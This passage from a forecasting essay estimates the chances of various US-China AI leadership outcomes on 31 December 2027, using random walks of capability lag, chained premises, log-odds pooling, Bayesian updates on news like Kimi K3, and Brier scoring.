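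Turning the random walk into a forecast for the final day requires two more assumptions. The first is the weight on each starting lag, which is 50% for four months, 40% for seven and 10% for nine. Four months gets the most weight because general indices usually show a shorter lag than private tests. Nine months gets some weight in case the publishers move towards private questions, as Artificial Analysis did in October with its other index.

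The second assumption is that the gap will drift two months in America's favour by the end of 2027. The limits on renting chips and the stronger defences against distillation could each set China back by more than two months. But their effects overlap, and Chinese developers will look for substitutes.

| Position on 31 December 2027 | No drift | Two-month drift |
|---|---|---|
| US ahead by 12 months or more | 6.1% | 14.5% |
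| US ahead by 1 to 12 months | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| Within one month | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| China ahead by 1 month or more | 4.8% | 1.4% |

The decimals let readers check the arithmetic, but the evidence doesn't support that much precision. Drift more than doubles the chance of a twelve-month lead but hardly affects the most likely outcome. If the expected lag at the end of 2027 were nine months, the upper figure Tom's Hardware reports, the chance of a lag of twelve months or more would be 20%.

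### Multiplying along the chain to irrelevance

A random walk can't estimate the probability that one country becomes irrelevant, because this has never happened between major powers in AI and depends on more than test scores. We can instead assign a probability to each premise in the argument for a decisive lead, assuming the earlier premises are true, and multiply the probabilities. All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

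| Premise | Sceptical | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research | 20% | 70% |
| Progress becomes several times faster | 25% | 60% |
| Rivals get the speed-up late | 20% | 50% |
| The lead produces power that rivals can't answer | 5% | 20% |
| The leader uses it before rivals catch up | 20% | 40% |
| **All five** | **0.01%** | **1.7%** |

The two results differ by a factor of 168, although no single input differs by more than a factor of four. The fourth premise has the lowest probabilities because China has nuclear weapons. The criteria require irrelevance to last six months, so the whole chain would have to be complete by 30 June 2027, less than seven months from now. This means even the fast-progress inputs are on the high side.

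This method has two common errors. One is to ignore dependence between the premises. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the fast-progress inputs are right and a 70% chance that the sceptical ones are (assumptions). The correct calculation takes the weighted average of the two results:

0.3 × 1.7% + 0.7 × 0.01% ≈ 0.5%

The premises tend to be true together. If AI takes over research quickly, the later steps are more likely too. Averaging the inputs for each premise and then multiplying the averages therefore gives too low a figure, 0.09%, which is less than a fifth of the correct answer.

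The other error is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. The five premises describe only one way for other countries to become irrelevant. An American developer might instead find a practical way to break encryption without any general speed-up, or a political collapse might remove a rival. Each extra route adds to the total probability. Dividing a route into many steps can also make an outcome look unlikely, since ten steps with an 80% chance each give only an 11% chance overall.

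The omitted routes raise the 0.5% a little and the six-month rule lowers it, so the forecast keeps it at 0.5%.

### Combining the estimates

There are now several estimates of the chance that China leads on the final day. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is

ln(p / (1 − p))

and the combined forecast is the probability whose log-odds equal the average. Four estimates go in, with equal weights (an assumption):

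- **Base rate:** 9.5%, which is half of 19%, because reaching first place is not the same as keeping it.
- **Random walk without drift:** 4.8%.
- **Random walk with drift:** 1.4%.
- **Justin Lin's estimate:** 3%. The former Qwen chief's forecast implied at most 5% to 8% for this period, and the figure here is about half of that for the same reason as the base rate.

Averaging the log-odds gives 3.8%, and averaging the probabilities directly gives 4.7%. Both averages exclude the State of AI Report's prediction about a Chinese leaderboard win because such a win would be much easier to achieve. They also exclude the Metaculus forecast of a three-month lag because it is evidence about the starting lag, not about who leads.

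Writers disagree about whether to average probabilities or log-odds. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, averaging log-odds gives 3.2% and averaging probabilities gives 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example to argue for averaging probabilities. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) argues for geometric pooling, the family of methods that includes averaging log-odds, by comparing each method with what a Bayesian would conclude after treating other people's opinions as evidence. When everyone starts from the same prior, geometric pooling can match the Bayesian answer, but averaging probabilities can do so only in trivial cases.

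How to average the estimates should depend on why they differ. Averaging log-odds suits forecasters who have each seen part of the evidence, because it lets a well-founded 1% pull the result down strongly. The plain average is right when one of two pictures of the world is true and nobody knows which, as with the two sets of inputs for irrelevance. Averaging their log-odds with the same 30% and 70% weights would have given 0.05% instead of 0.5%, almost discarding the possibility that fast progress is coming.

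Pushing the combined estimate further from 50% would be a mistake here, because three of the four estimates rely on the same Epoch scores. Some forecasters make this adjustment when they think each contributor knew something the others did not.

There is no outside forecast to include for the twelve-month outcome, so its estimate comes from the two random walks alone. Averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 9.5%. Because both indices must agree, this is lowered to 8% and China's probability from 3.8% to 3%; the sizes of both reductions are assumptions. The remaining probability is 82% for a smaller American lead, 6.5% for no clear leader and 0.5% for irrelevance.

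The last adjustment assumes a 5% chance that something the models leave out, such as theft or an American stall, makes them useless. It treats the four outcomes other than irrelevance as equally likely in that case. China's probability becomes 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 25%, or about 4%. The adjustment also raises the twelve-month outcome to 9% and no clear leader to 7.5%, and lowers the smaller American lead to 79%. More than a quarter of China's final 4% comes from this allowance, so that figure depends heavily on a guess.

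### Updating on news

A forecast made in December 2026 needs revising as news arrives. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

odds after the news = odds before × (chance of this news if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. News that is almost as likely when the claim is false should hardly change the forecast.

The response to Kimi K3 shows how easily people overreact. The day after the model came out in July 2026, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*. The article cited K3's win on Arena's front-end leaderboard and its text ranking above Claude Opus 4.8, though it added that newer American models could restore some of the lead.

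We can estimate how much a headline saying that China had drawn level in general capability should raise the probability that it had. CAISI had recently put the best DeepSeek model eight months behind, so we assume a prior of 3%. We also assume a 90% chance of such a headline if the claim were true and a 30% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and the headline raises the probability from 3% to about 8.5%. To raise it to 90%, the headline would have to be about 290 times as likely if China had caught up as if it had not.

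The 30% is plausible because similar claims keep appearing. In April, Stanford HAI described the gap as almost completely closed. On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure came from comparing two LiveBench scores, 83.4 and 81.1, and only three of the test's top 15 models were Chinese. Three weeks later, the new version of the Intelligence Index showed a gap of 12 points. Qian attributes the demand for such claims to a fear of losing.

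Stronger evidence came within days, when UK AISI / CAISI found K3 far below the best American models in cyber security. Assuming this result had a 5% chance if there were parity and a 70% chance if there were not, it would lower the probability of parity from 8.5% to under 1%.

K3 was still important news. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came second only to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, so leaked questions can't explain the result. On the Epoch scores published later, K3's release cut China's lag from 7.1 months to 4.4. scaling01 had estimated a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months from preliminary results, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index.

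With the random walk, that drop raises the chance of China drawing level within thirteen months from 5% to 22%. No better Chinese model had come out by the end of August, so the lag had grown to 5.9 months and the chance had fallen to 10%. Even a careful forecaster will overreact if they use the lag on release day, when it is lowest, so an average over several months is safer.

The same rule applies to signs that China is falling behind. One such sign would be that Moonshot has not released Kimi K4 by July 2027 and no other Chinese developer has filled the gap. If we assume this is three times as likely in a world heading for a twelve-month lag as in one that is not, the probability of that lag would rise from 9% to 23%.

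### Scoring the forecast

With more than two outcomes, the Brier score adds the squared errors for all of them:

Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where oᵢ is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. This forecast would score 0.06 if the US leads by less than twelve months, 1.46 if it leads by twelve or more and 1.56 if China leads. Someone who gave all five outcomes 20% would score 0.8 whatever happened.

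Small probabilities are especially hard to check. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 1% and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't happen, their scores under the simple two-outcome rule are 0.0001 and 0.0025, a difference that almost any other question would outweigh. The result is only 1.04 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. It would take 73 similar questions, with none of the events happening, to favour the 1% forecaster by 20 to 1, and no one will see that many contests for the AI frontier.

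If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.98 for the 1% forecast and 0.90 for the 5% forecast. Both look very bad, even though the event was five times as likely under the 5% forecast. Forecasters can only show that they estimate small probabilities well by answering many questions about other subjects.

The difference can matter a great deal before the result is known. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of D is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above C / D. Suppose a European government could spend €100 million on a fallback system, and a foreign monopoly on advanced AI would otherwise cost it €5 billion (both figures are invented). The threshold is 2%. At 1% the expected loss is €50 million, so the system isn't worth buying, but at 5% it is €250 million, so the system is well worth buying. Choosing 0.1% or 2% as the probability of irrelevance could therefore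 change policy, even though no score will ever establish which figure was right.

### The ranges

The central estimates add up to 100%. The ranges are judgements based on varying the assumptions one or two at a time, so they need not add up to 100%. The United States dominates by the twelve-month standard in the first two outcomes, which have a combined probability of 9.5%. For China to lead by twelve months, the gap would have to shift by at least fifteen months within thirteen months, which is very unlikely without a shock. The probability that neither country dominates is therefore about 90%.

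| Outcome on 31 December 2027 | Central estimate | Range | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US leads and others are irrelevant | 0.5% | 0.01–2% | Whether faster AI research produces power that a nuclear-armed rival can't answer |
| US leads by 12 months or more | 9% | 4–20% | The drift: how much China loses from limits on rented chips and distillation |
| US leads by less | 79% | 65–88% | The lag today, and how far it usually moves in a year |
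| No clear leader | 7.5% | 3–15% | Which indices settle the question |
| China leads | 4% | 1–10% | The chance of a sudden jump that past changes in the lag don't show |
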